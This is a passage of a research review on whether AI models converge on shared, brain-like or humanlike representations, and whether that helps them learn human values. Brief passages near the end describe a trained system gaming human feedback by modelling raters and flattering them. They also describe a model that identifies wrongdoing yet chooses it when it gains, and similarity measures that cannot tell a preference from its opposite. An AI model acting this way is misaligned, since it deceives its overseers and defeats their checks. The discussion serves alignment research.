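On the Wikipedia data, the best score between a vision and a language model was 0.143, compared with 0.538 between two vision models. With better captions, the vision-language score rose above 0.3, higher than the score between the image and text parts of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It was still well below the score of about 0.5 for models of the same kind. These comparisons show that the trend continues in newer models, but because they all used 1,024 pairs at a time, they don't answer the objection about coarse categories.

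### What the shared structure is about

It is also unclear what the models would be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on this. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that similarity scores alone could never settle the question.

Their argument uses the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor described in 1987. Suppose a pattern of brain activity occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and occasionally when they see a horse in poor light. If the pattern represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person has made no mistake about the horse. A theory of representation has to explain why the response to the horse is a mistake. Comparing two systems doesn't explain this, because both could respond to the horse in the same way.

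According to one family of theories, what a state represents depends on its function. A state represents dogs if its function is to help the system respond to dogs. In the classic versions, these functions come from evolution, which would exclude AI systems. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which a state can also acquire a function through learning or design. To find out what a network's activity represents, researchers would then have to study the mechanism, identifying which later parts of the network use the activity and how this contributes to success on a task.

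The critique challenges the idea that convergence reveals the structure of reality itself. Landau and Keren accept that the hypothesis has a more modest reading, on which models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data. This is the version that Huh and colleagues define mathematically. Fodor's problem is a weaker objection to it than the evidence about distances and coarse categories.

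### Agreement without shared reasoning

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They tested 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). The 14 smaller models formed the main group, and the two largest served as a check. Each model answered 800 problems, split equally among mathematics, science, common sense and questions that invite popular misconceptions. They recorded each model's activity at the last word or word fragment of the problem and compared models mainly by centered kernel alignment (CKA).

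Untrained models with random connections were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Usama and Chang conclude that shared architecture accounts for much of the similarity and that training makes models less alike.

They did not use null calibration, so some of this similarity is probably inflation. With 800 problems and 4,096 units, a common width for models of this size, the noise formula gives a CKA of 0.84. Gröger and colleagues also found that raw CKA rises with width for unrelated random networks given the same inputs, while the calibrated score stays at zero. But mutual nearest neighbours, which has a baseline below 0.01 here, also scored untrained models higher (0.592) than trained ones (0.435). Untrained models may agree because they all respond to surface features such as the length and wording of a problem. This would not so easily explain the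 match between vision and language models, because one receives an image and the other a caption.

Three further results concern reasoning more directly.

- **Difficulty.** Models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones.
- **Stages of processing.** Similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point.
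- **Use of shared information.** A classifier trained on one model's activity predicted whether another model would answer correctly 66% of the time. Removing the relevant directions from a model's activity changed only 1.5% of its answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one.

The first result contradicts a simple reading of the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that models should be most alike where they represent the world correctly. The result also held in the models with about 70 billion parameters. The absolute values mean little, because each group contained only a little over 200 problems, and with so few problems the noise formula gives about 0.95 for layers of 4,096 units. But the groups were nearly the same size, so sample size alone cannot explain the difference between them, and the mutual nearest neighbours measure showed the same difference.

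The drop in the later layers is large and appeared in nearly all pairs of models, but it is indirect evidence about reasoning. Late layers prepare an output in each model's own vocabulary, so they could differ even between models that solved the problem in the same way. The classifier result is weaker evidence, because the classifier barely beat always guessing the more common outcome, which would have been right 62.9% of the time. It may have captured little of the information that determines the answers, and if so, removing what it captured would have little effect.

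The results show that models can score as highly similar on the usual measures while giving different answers. Pairs of models that disagreed about an answer even had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that agreed (0.906). Usama and Chang warn against assuming that convergence leads towards the truth, because models may also fail in the same ways.

### Whether the convergence includes brains

If models are approaching a representation that brains already have, whatever makes models more alike should also make them match brains better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) checks this prediction against 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025. It examines whether the match improves with model size and performance, a wider range of training tasks, and training on several kinds of data, such as text and images.

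The most consistent finding was that models trained on several kinds of data usually predicted brain activity better, especially in regions that process meaning. The evidence on training tasks was mixed. One study of 25 models found that those trained to follow instructions matched brain activity 6% better on average, while another found no significant benefit when it compared models of the same size.

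The evidence on size was mixed too. Several studies found that larger models matched the brain better, and in one the score rose with the logarithm of model size. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and width, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions. This suggests that the match levels off early as models become more capable, as it does for vision models.

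López-Cardona and colleagues read the studies as generally supporting the hypothesis, though not uniformly. That reading seems generous because 22 of the 25 studies used regression, and two models' regression scores could both improve without their geometry becoming more alike. Lin and colleagues' result also suggests that width can inflate regression scores, much as it inflates CKA.

In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The recordings came from six people watching three hours of the television series *The Big Bang Theory*. The researchers also fed the video to vision models and written descriptions of the scenes to language models.

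The calibration had to change because brain activity in one ten-second window resembles activity in the next. Shuffling the windows would destroy this resemblance and make the baseline too low. Waehner and colleagues instead shifted one series in time relative to the other, which kept each series intact but broke the link between them. The correction made a difference for one family of EEG models, whose raw neighbour score with DINOv2 rose with model size, because the baseline rose about as fast.

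EEG models whose activity better predicted standard features of the signal, such as the strength of its rhythms, were more similar to EEG models from other families, as measured by both mutual nearest neighbours and CKA. The better EEG models also had a higher CKA with language models, but not consistently with vision models. Their neighbour scores showed no consistent trend with either. Gröger and colleagues found the reverse for vision and language, where the neighbour trend remained and the CKA trend mostly disappeared.

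Waehner and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that simple sensory features dominate the local neighbourhoods in EEG, while shared meaning appears only in the overall arrangement. The reversal may also not be robust, since the study used six participants, one dataset and 14 models. Because those models were trained on brain recordings, the study shows that different ways of modelling EEG lead to similar results, not that vision or language models become more brain-like as they become more capable.

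### Tools that transfer between models

Shared structure would help interpretability if researchers could study one model in detail and apply what they learned to others. Researchers can test for shared structure with model stitching, which connects the early layers of model A to the later layers of model B through a small trained adapter. If the combined network still performs well, B's later layers can use A's representation, which a similarity score alone can't show.

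Huh and colleagues describe several studies that found compatible representations in different models. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi stitched together vision networks trained on different sets of photographs and found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Another group connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer, and the combined system performed well at describing images and answering questions about them. A third group did without a trained connecting layer. They represented each input by its similarities to other inputs, which allowed an encoder trained in English to work with a decoder trained in French. Researchers have also found individual units, called "Rosetta neurons", that respond to the same patterns in several vision models.

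An interpretability tool could transfer in a similar way. Suppose researchers have recorded model A's activity, a, and found weights w such that the weighted sum w·a shows whether A is processing a question about medicine. They could run both A and another model, B, on the same texts and use regression to learn a matrix M that converts B's activity, b, into A's. The sum w·(Mb) should then detect medical questions in B without labeled examples for B.

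The two main measures in the debate about convergence, nearest-neighbour agreement and CKA, don't test whether a tool built for model A will work on model B after conversion by a linear map. Two models can agree on nearest neighbours even when no linear map between them is accurate. They can also have a low CKA and an exact linear map, if one stretches some directions more than the other. A better test would apply the converted tool to new texts, then alter B's activity along the corresponding direction and check whether its behaviour changes as expected. Usama and Chang cite some encouraging evidence of this kind from 2025, when Youcheng Huang and colleagues used linear maps between language models to transfer changes in behaviour.

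Usama and Chang expect that findings about how models process their input will transfer between architectures, but that most findings about reasoning in late layers will not. They infer this from the drop in CKA and did not try to transfer any tools. Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching results also suggest this pattern. Similar models may also differ in how their functions are distributed across attention heads, the components of language models that collect information from other parts of the text. Disabling the most important of the heads tested changed 43% to 63% of correct answers in four models with one common design, but 20% in two models with another design, in which heads share some of their parts. A head described in one model may therefore have no counterpart in another, even if a converted weighted sum works well.

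Transfer from brains to models is harder still. Regression can map between brain activity and network activity, but brain recordings are partial and noisy. Researchers also cannot stitch the later layers of a network onto a visual cortex to check whether the result still recognises objects. For now, tools are more likely to transfer between two language models, whose full activity researchers can record and alter, than from neuroscience to a language model.

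## Training networks to match brains or human judgements

Most of the networks in the preceding sections differed in size, training data and architecture as well as in how well they matched the brain. If the better-matched ones also behave more like people, any of those other differences could be the reason. To separate these possible causes, researchers train copies of one network that differ, as far as possible, only in how strongly training pushes their activity towards brain recordings or human judgements. They then measure something this training did not target.

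A property that correlates with a network's resistance to adversarial images may not cause it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks*, studied vision networks that varied in this resistance. Networks that relied more on a middle band of detail, neither coarse nor fine, were more resistant, with a correlation of 0.98. People depend on the same band to recognise objects, which made it a plausible explanation. But when Shao and colleagues trained new networks to rely on that band, they were less resistant than ordinary networks. Reliance on the band was probably a by-product of whatever had made the first networks resistant.

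### Fitting vision networks to brain recordings

A common method is to give a network two outputs and train both at once. One output names the object in a photograph, and the other predicts the brain activity that the photograph evokes. Training reduces

total error = naming error + w × brain prediction error,

where w sets how much the brain data count.

Joel Dapello and colleagues fitted networks to recordings from macaque IT cortex. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), this made the networks more resistant to adversarial images and made their behaviour more like people's. Other groups have used recordings from V1. *Monkey upload* notes that most of these studies also found better robustness, but argues that V1 is a poor guide because its responses change with the slightest change in the image.

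Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, compared seven regions along the human visual pathway for recognising objects. They trained their networks on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, far more than anyone has viewed in a scanner. So for each region, they fitted a separate model to fMRI recordings of people looking at natural scenes and used its predictions as the brain data.

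All seven guided networks resisted attacks better than an unguided one, and guidance from regions later in the pathway helped more. V1 and V2 helped least, V4 helped more, and a region at the border of the temporal and occipital lobes helped most. The order was the same with four other attack methods and on a second set of images, where the gains were smaller. It also held when the researchers froze the networks and used their activity to write captions, so the benefit was not limited to naming objects. But Shao and colleagues reported accuracy under attack as a share of each network's accuracy on unaltered images, so a decline in ordinary recognition would not show up in these comparisons.

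The guided networks also relied more on shape, as people do. Given a picture with a llama's shape and broccoli's texture, the unguided network usually classified it by texture. Networks guided by later regions used shape more often.

IT neurons may not be especially robust, so the networks' robustness may not come from that of the neurons. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) measured how strongly small pixel changes can affect individual sites in monkey IT, and reported that networks trained on adversarial images may already be equally robust.

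Making a network robust does not reliably improve its match to the brain either. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency preference and predictivity*, adversarially trained networks predicted recordings from macaque V1 better than ordinary networks did. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared nine such networks with recordings from monkey V4 and IT and found no improvement, even though the networks had become much less similar to ordinary ones.

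### Fitting networks to human similarity judgements

Human judgements are easier to collect than brain recordings, and they also reflect how people organise what they see. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used judgements of which of three pictures is the odd one out. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature* in November 2025.

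Their method, AligNet, has three steps.

1. A large vision network, the teacher, learns from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million human judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects. Its connections stay fixed, and training finds only a linear transformation of its final activity that makes its choices more like people's.
2. The adjusted teacher judges 10 million new triplets of ImageNet photographs. Two photographs in each triplet come from one cluster of similar images and the third from another.
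3. Other networks, the students, learn to reproduce the teacher's judgements, with a penalty for moving too far from their original connection strengths.

The teacher's judgements are probabilities. If s(i, j) is the similarity of pictures i and j, the probability that they are the closest pair is

exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, j) + exp s(i, k) + exp s(j, k)].

Suppose a dog and a wolf have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 to a car. The probability that the car is the odd one out is e^3 / (e^3 + e^1 + e^1), or about 79%. Because the first step also uses probabilities estimated from the human answers, the teacher learns which triplets people find difficult as well as which picture they choose. Its agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44% to 62%. Guessing would give 33%, and the estimated ceiling is 67%.

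As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the second and third steps with the unadjusted teacher. These students received the same kind of training from the same large network, but without any human judgements. To test all the students, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people. The table gives the average agreement with the majority answer for seven student networks, calculated from the published results.

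| Triplet | Original networks | Control, without human judgements | AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three different categories | 44% | 55% | 67% | 62% |
| three images from one category | 52% | 58% | 61% | 66% |
| two from one category, one from another | 87% | 91% | 94% | 89% |

A network can exceed the agreement among people because individuals often disagree with the majority. For triplets from three different categories, the control accounts for 10 or 11 of the 23 percentage points gained, so the human judgements contributed slightly more than half. In the other two rows, the control accounts for most of the gain.

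The students also became uncertain about the triplets that people found hard. For three different categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times, which had been between −0.01 and 0.18, rose to about 0.5. In another test, the researchers selected the pairs of images on which an AligNet student and its control disagreed most, and asked 49 people how similar the images were in content. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet student's similarities and at −0.12 with the control's. Because the pairs were extreme cases, the result does not show how often the human judgements make such a difference.

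The training also improved performance on tasks unrelated to picking the odd one out. When networks had to learn new categories from one labelled example each, AligNet helped in 32 of 40 comparisons. When networks had learned a category from some of its members, such as certain breeds of dog, it consistently helped them recognise other members. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

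The control also showed most of the improvement in learning from few examples, which Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute largely to the teacher and the training method. Human judgements added a small but statistically significant benefit, and AligNet outperformed the control in 80 of 110 comparisons.

Training on human judgements did not always help. Training two networks directly on THINGS, without a teacher, nearly always made them worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example. These networks overfitted, and they matched even the THINGS judgements less well than AligNet students did. AligNet training made SigLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, slightly worse at recognising corrupted images and artistic renditions. A stronger successor, SigLIP2, gained little or nothing on the altered versions of ImageNet and sometimes lost accuracy. AligNet did not clearly improve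 on simpler adjustments for judgements within the fruit, furniture and vegetable categories, perhaps because THINGS contains fewer of these objects.

### When low similarity also helps

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argue in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* that a network's similarity to people has a U-shaped relationship with how well it learns, so an increase in similarity does not always help.

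In their theory, a person teaches a network about a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to a cat than to a chair?" The network interprets each answer using its own sense of which objects are alike, so some answers will be wrong from its point of view. If a fraction ε of them are wrong, the information that the network gets from each answer, in bits, is

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε),

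and the number of answers it needs is proportional to 1/C. With 10% wrong, it needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with none wrong, and with 30% wrong about 8.4 times as many. With 50% wrong, the answers are useless. But with 90% wrong, the network again needs only 1.9 times as many, because it can learn to reverse each answer.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 human similarity judgements. They did not change any model's similarity to people, so the evidence is correlational. The models most similar to people were the best at learning from few examples, and the least similar models did better than those in between. Robustness followed the same pattern. By one measure of similarity, the five most similar models averaged 60% accuracy on ImageNet-A, the five closest to average similarity 10%, and the five least similar 31%.

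The data fit the theory less closely than the shared U shape suggests. The theory predicts the worst learning where a model and people agree on half the questions, but the statistical test put the bottom of the curve at the average similarity of the 491 models, whether or not that matched the halfway point. In the theory, a model that groups images in a way unrelated to people's would learn worst, and only a model that systematically reverses human judgements would benefit from low similarity. Models from the same family also clustered together. Nearly all the MobileNets, which are small models, had low to medium similarity and learned poorly, while all the BEiT models had very low similarity and learned well. The left side of the curve may therefore reflect how particular families were built and trained.

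AligNet's control is a further reason to doubt that intermediate similarity to people makes networks worse at learning from few examples. It raised several networks' agreement with people from near chance to an intermediate level, and they still got most of the improvement in this kind of learning.

Even so, the study suggests that a more humanlike network is not always better. Networks can learn well without being very similar to people, as BEiT models did. The benefits of similarity also depend on the task. Similarity was less closely related to learning for pictures of clothing than for ordinary photographs, and less still for handwritten digits. Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect human representations to be of little use in areas such as protein folding, where people have no particular skill.

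### Language models trained away from the brain

Researchers can also test whether the match matters by lowering it. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, did this with BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with about one billion parameters. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. They made three versions of each language model.

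- The misaligned version had an added output that learned to predict the recordings. Normally, training would also adjust the language model to make this prediction easier. Merlin and Toneva reversed that adjustment, so the model's activity became less informative about the brain. Meanwhile, the model continued to practise predicting words.
- The preserving version went through the same procedure with the brain images in scrambled order. The reversal then had no real relationship between text and brain activity to remove.
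- The tuned version received the correctly ordered images without the reversal, which increased its brain match.

Merlin and Toneva compared misaligned and preserving versions only where they differed significantly in brain match but not in the ability to predict words. They then tested the versions on more than 200 datasets covering syntax, semantics, morphology (word forms), reasoning and discourse. Each test measured how well a small classifier could identify a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activity.

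| Model and text | Did lowering the match do significant harm overall? | Areas with a significant loss | Did the tuned version significantly beat the original overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | yes | all five | no |
| BERT, *Moth* | yes | syntax, semantics | yes |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | not quite (p = 0.055) | none | no |
| GPT-2, *Moth* | no | none | yes |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | yes | syntax, semantics | yes |
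| Llama, *Moth* | yes | syntax, morphology | yes |

The preserving versions did significantly better when Merlin and Toneva averaged over all six combinations, but no single area showed a significant difference on average. Performance in reasoning and discourse was significantly worse only in BERT with *Harry Potter*. The lack of an effect in GPT-2 with the *Moth* stories is not strong counterevidence, because the procedure significantly lowered the brain match for only three of the six readers.

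The tuned versions beat the preserving ones in all six combinations, with significant average gains in syntax and semantics but not in the other areas. This comparison is less well controlled because the two versions differ in the reversal as well as in the order of the brain images, and reversed training on scrambled data may itself do some damage. The comparison with the original models avoids this problem, but its results were less consistent. The main scores also count how often one version significantly beat another, so a high score could reflect many small differences.

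### Regularisation, extra information or the brain

Brain data might improve a network for reasons that have little to do with brains. A second task, such as predicting brain data, can act as a regulariser, which discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely. It can also provide extra information about the training examples, as more labels would.

There is good evidence that brain guidance does more than simple regularisation. Shao and colleagues (2024) trained one network to match the output of an untrained predictor with random connections, and two others to match realistic brain responses to the wrong photographs. All three were about as vulnerable to attack as a network without a second task. They also trained five networks with different penalties on large connection weights, a standard regulariser. The penalties could make a network's output change about as smoothly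 as brain guidance did, but they did not produce the same preference for shape. Merlin and Toneva's scrambled images are a similar control for language models.

These controls don't rule out extra information as the source of the benefit. Scrambling removes all the information the brain data contain about a particular photograph or sentence, including information that isn't specific to brains. A stricter control would train the network on an equally informative target from another source, such as the activity of a stronger vision network. AligNet's control does this for human judgements. The extra information explained most of the improvement in learning from few examples, but only about half of the improvement on triplets from three different categories. The brain-guided networks may not need very specific information. In 2026, Shao and colleagues reported that coarse features of the geometry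 of human brain activity were enough to reproduce the robustness benefit, at least qualitatively. A broad arrangement of categories might be available from sources other than a brain.

The same gap affects Merlin and Toneva's conclusion that brain match is necessary for linguistic competence. Their procedure removes the parts of a model's activity that help predict fMRI recordings, and much of what it removes is probably information about word meaning and context. A model that has lost some of that information should do worse on tests of semantics, whether or not anything specific to brains matters. The results support the weaker claim that language models benefit from information that brains also represent. To test the stronger claim, researchers could use the same method to remove a similar amount of linguistic information that does not help predict the recordings.

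### Which behaviour became easier to predict

Predictability improves most clearly for similarity judgements. After AligNet training, people's choices and hesitations better predicted a network's choices and uncertainty, including for photographs that were not in the human training data. But the test questions had the same form as the training questions, so this shows generalisation to new images, not to a new kind of behaviour.

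Robustness makes a network more predictable in a narrower sense, because its answer is less likely to change when someone alters a few pixels, but its remaining mistakes need not be humanlike. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites studies in which robust networks and people still got different images wrong, and the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes a similar point about categories. Those findings concern robustness in general, whereas Dapello's networks were fitted to brain recordings and became both more robust and more humanlike in their behaviour. Shao's networks also became more humanlike by shifting from texture to shape, but knowing this general preference would not let someone predict which particular images a network will get wrong.

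Users can rely more on a network that generalises better, for example by recognising unfamiliar breeds of dog more often, but they may be no better at predicting which breeds it will miss.

The language experiments measured which properties a classifier could read from a model's activity, but not how the misaligned and tuned versions differ in what they write. None of these experiments tested how brain data affect an AI agent's decisions over a long task, or how well people could forecast a network's answers, including its mistakes, before and after training. If forecasts improved more for a brain-trained network than for an equally accurate control, that would be direct evidence that a brain match makes a system easier to predict.

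## Human-like representations and human values

The networks trained on brain data and similarity judgements mostly sorted photographs or processed sentences, so those experiments reveal little about what a system would choose. Some researchers still expect humanlike representations to help AI systems learn human values.

### Why a shared view of the world might help

Nobody can show an AI system every situation it will meet, so it has to extend a few examples of approval and disapproval to new cases. Its representation determines which cases it treats as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a robot assistant whose owner mildly penalizes it for stealing candy. If the robot groups actions as people do, it should also avoid other actions the owner considers harmful, including worse ones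 it has never tried. But if it groups them by the objects involved, it may learn only to leave candy alone.

This is the same kind of benefit that vision networks got from brain data and human judgements, which improved their robustness and few-shot learning. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that a system that behaves well in tests may not behave well elsewhere, so training and checking outputs may not be enough. They cite Zou and colleagues, who found directions in a model's activity related to honesty and shifted the activity along them to make the model more honest. That method works only if the model already has a usable representation of honesty. Mineault and colleagues' roadmap for using neuroscience in AI safety likewise proposes fine-tuning AI systems on brain data.

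The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that networks may acquire such representations without any special training. He calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The concept "tree" leaves out the positions of the tree's molecules, because their effects are lost in noise before they reach a distant observer. A system with limited capacity that has to predict the world should therefore use concepts like "tree", and many image networks have simple internal signals for trees. Wentworth expects "human" to be a natural abstraction too, and expects it to include information about human values, much as "tree" includes information about branching patterns.

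Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would represent human values in some simple form, but only a 10% to 20% chance that further training would then make a system pursue those values. Together, these give roughly a 10% chance for the whole path. Wentworth later applied the 70% estimate to the things people care about, and was less sure about values themselves.

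The second estimate is low because human feedback is an imperfect proxy for what people want. If raters approve of answers that sound helpful, a system could earn that approval by using its representation of what people value, or by modelling the raters and telling them what they like to hear. Wentworth's hopeful scenario requires feedback that is good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn how the raters produce it, and Wentworth says this middle range may not exist. Even in this optimistic account, most of the doubt is about whether a system that represents human values will pursue them.

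### Fifty actions and a human reward

Wynn and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment in which an agent repeatedly chose between actions. They adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios. These included "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe". Two hundred people rated the actions from 0 to 100, with 20 people for each of ten qualities, such as morality, honesty, fairness and compassion. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, giving more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs.

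The agent was a simple statistical learner, and it worked as follows.

1. It received a fixed table of similarities between the actions, which served as its representation.
2. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions, drawn from a set of 25.
3. Its reward was the average human rating of the chosen action, plus a little noise. It used the reward to update its predictions for similar actions.
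4. After the last step, learning stopped, and the agent had to choose among the other 25 actions, which it had never tried.

Wynn and colleagues counted a choice as bad if people had rated the action below 50. To vary how humanlike the agent's representation was, they used similarity tables from 20 language models. Sixteen of the models turn texts into lists of numbers that can be compared, and the other four were GPT models asked to rate similarity. The correlations between the models' tables and the human one ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the most humanlike table was not a close match. They did 100 runs with each table.

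The table below shows how an agent's similarity to people correlates with its results for five of the ten qualities. Similarity helped where it correlates positively with reward and negatively with bad choices.

| Quality that people rated | Reward while learning | Bad choices while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
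| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

The results on new actions support the hopeful case well. For nine of the ten qualities, agents with more humanlike similarities earned more and made fewer bad choices. Wynn and colleagues report no significant effect for the tenth, difficulty. They suggest that how hard people find an action depends on their own abilities, so difficulty is less of a shared value than the others.

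The evidence on harm during learning is weaker. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, the more humanlike agents made more bad choices while they were learning, although they earned more on average. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents chose more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer rated near zero. That is arguably still safer, but for these four of the ten qualities, the count of bad choices does not support the claim of safer learning.

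In a further experiment, Wynn and colleagues gradually shifted each model's similarity table towards the human one, and every model's performance improved. This is better evidence than comparing different models, because only the similarities changed.

The claim that humanlike agents learn values faster rests mostly on simulations. Wynn and colleagues invented moral scores for 50 actions, ran over 2,300 experiments with three types of learner, and counted the steps until an agent picked the best available action five times in a row. The more accurate an agent's similarities were, the fewer steps it needed (correlations of −0.61 to −0.74). Agents with very inaccurate similarities did worse than a standard method that used no similarities. But Wynn and colleagues calculated the correct similarities from the moral scores, so two actions were alike exactly when they were about equally good or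 bad. These similarities already group the actions by moral score, so an agent given them only has to learn which end of the scale is good. Human similarity ratings also reflect other features, such as whether two actions both involve a taxi.

### What the reward supplied

In all these experiments, the agent learned what to favour from the reward, which consisted of human ratings. Wynn and colleagues' mathematical analysis makes the division of labour clear. In its simplest case, an agent has feedback on two actions and must predict the score of a new one that is equally similar to both:

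prediction = s(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + r).

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two known scores, with 0 as neutral, s is the similarity of the new action to each known one, and r is the similarity of the known actions to each other. Suppose people rate two kinds of theft at −20 and −40, and r is 0.5. An agent that represents a third kind of theft as fairly similar to both (s = 0.6) predicts −24 and will probably avoid it, while one that represents it as much less similar (s = 0.1) predicts −4 and may well try it.

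The representation affects the prediction only through s and r, and the values affect it only through y₁ and y₂. Reversing the sign of the feedback, so that the thefts score +20 and +40, makes the first agent predict +24 for the third theft. Its humanlike representation then makes it better at finding new ways to steal. The same holds for any number of actions, because reversing the sign of every score reverses the sign of the prediction.

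Wynn and colleagues ran a control with a reward unrelated to morality, the number of characters in each action's description, so a "bad" choice was a short description. They also built a second similarity table in which actions were alike if their descriptions were about equally long. They did not reverse the ratings.

| Similarities | Reward | Average reward while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average reward on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
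|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| human | morality | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| length | morality | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| human | length | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| length | length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that representation matters. Both agents received the same moral feedback, but on new actions the one with human similarities made 18 bad choices, while the other, which could not tell which actions were morally alike, made 438. The comparison is extreme, however, because the second agent judged actions by the length of their descriptions, which no serious AI system would do.

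The third row shows how little the human similarities determined what the agent pursued. With the length reward, an agent that used people's own judgements of which actions are alike learned to prefer long descriptions, whatever they described. It did not generalise this preference to new actions. (The agent with length similarities did no better there, which Wynn and colleagues put down to its sensitivity to how they had divided the actions.)

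Finally, Wynn and colleagues told nine chatbots to get the maximum reward and had them choose among the actions. Similarity to people was only weakly related to the number of immoral choices (−0.16). Most of the chatbots averaged less than one immoral choice per run, and the worst averaged about three. Wynn and colleagues think this is because companies had already trained the chatbots to conform to human preferences. If so, the chatbots' good behaviour came largely from earlier feedback, and their representations could make little difference in this experiment.

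### Fine-tuning on brain activity during moral judgement

Brain recordings of people making moral judgments might seem a more direct source of human values than similarity ratings. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, used fMRI recordings from a 2013 study in which people read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each on a four-point scale. They fine-tuned four language models that are small by current standards, with 108 million to 864 million parameters. One added output predicted activity in 1,024 brain regions, and another answered everyday moral questions from the ETHICS dataset. They trained some copies only on the questions and others on both tasks, either together or one after the other.

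None of these procedures significantly improved the match between the models and brain activity. Training on both tasks together changed the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity from 0.217 to 0.213 in BERT-large, from 0.173 to 0.156 in RoBERTa-large and from 0.271 to 0.273 in DeBERTa-v2-xlarge. Karpov and colleagues had expected improvements in regions associated with moral reasoning and with understanding other minds, and used visual regions as a control. The models did no better in those regions than in the visual ones.

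Adding brain data did not reliably improve the moral answers either. Average accuracy was slightly higher with brain data in two models, including RoBERTa-large (80.6% with brain data, 79.0% without), and lower in the other two. But accuracy varied so much between runs that these differences mean little.

The training never produced a better brain match, so these null results do not rule out an effect of such a match on moral judgement. Karpov and colleagues conclude that the field needs more recordings of moral reasoning. Even a success would not have shown whether a model acts on human values, since ETHICS tests whether it can identify what people consider wrong. A system could pass such a test and still choose the wrong action when it had something to gain.

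### Identical representations and opposite choices

An agent can know what people value without choosing accordingly, as a small example shows. Two agents represent option A as (1, 0) and option B as (0, 1). Each agent scores an option by multiplying each of its two numbers by a weight and adding the results.

| | Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | A |
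| Second agent | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 | B |

The two agents have identical representations, so they score perfectly on every measure of similarity, yet they always choose differently. If doing nothing is a third option, represented as (0, 0), the first agent ranks A above B and B above doing nothing, and the second agent ranks the three in reverse.

The usual measures would not detect the difference between the two agents even if the comparison included the unit that holds the score, which is arguably the part that matters. With that unit included, the representations of A and B are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) in the first agent and (1, 0, −2) and (0, 1, −1) in the second. These differ, but the distance between A and B is √3 in both agents, and the distance from each to doing nothing is also the same. CKA is unaffected by reflections as well as rotations, so it remains at 1. A regression from one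 agent to the other also fits perfectly, by giving the third unit a weight of −1.

These measures can detect less symmetrical differences in values. If the second agent's weights were (1, 2), the distances from doing nothing would no longer match. But the measures cannot distinguish a preference from its exact opposite, the difference that matters most for safety. To detect that difference, a researcher has to look at how the score affects the choice or watch what the agent does.

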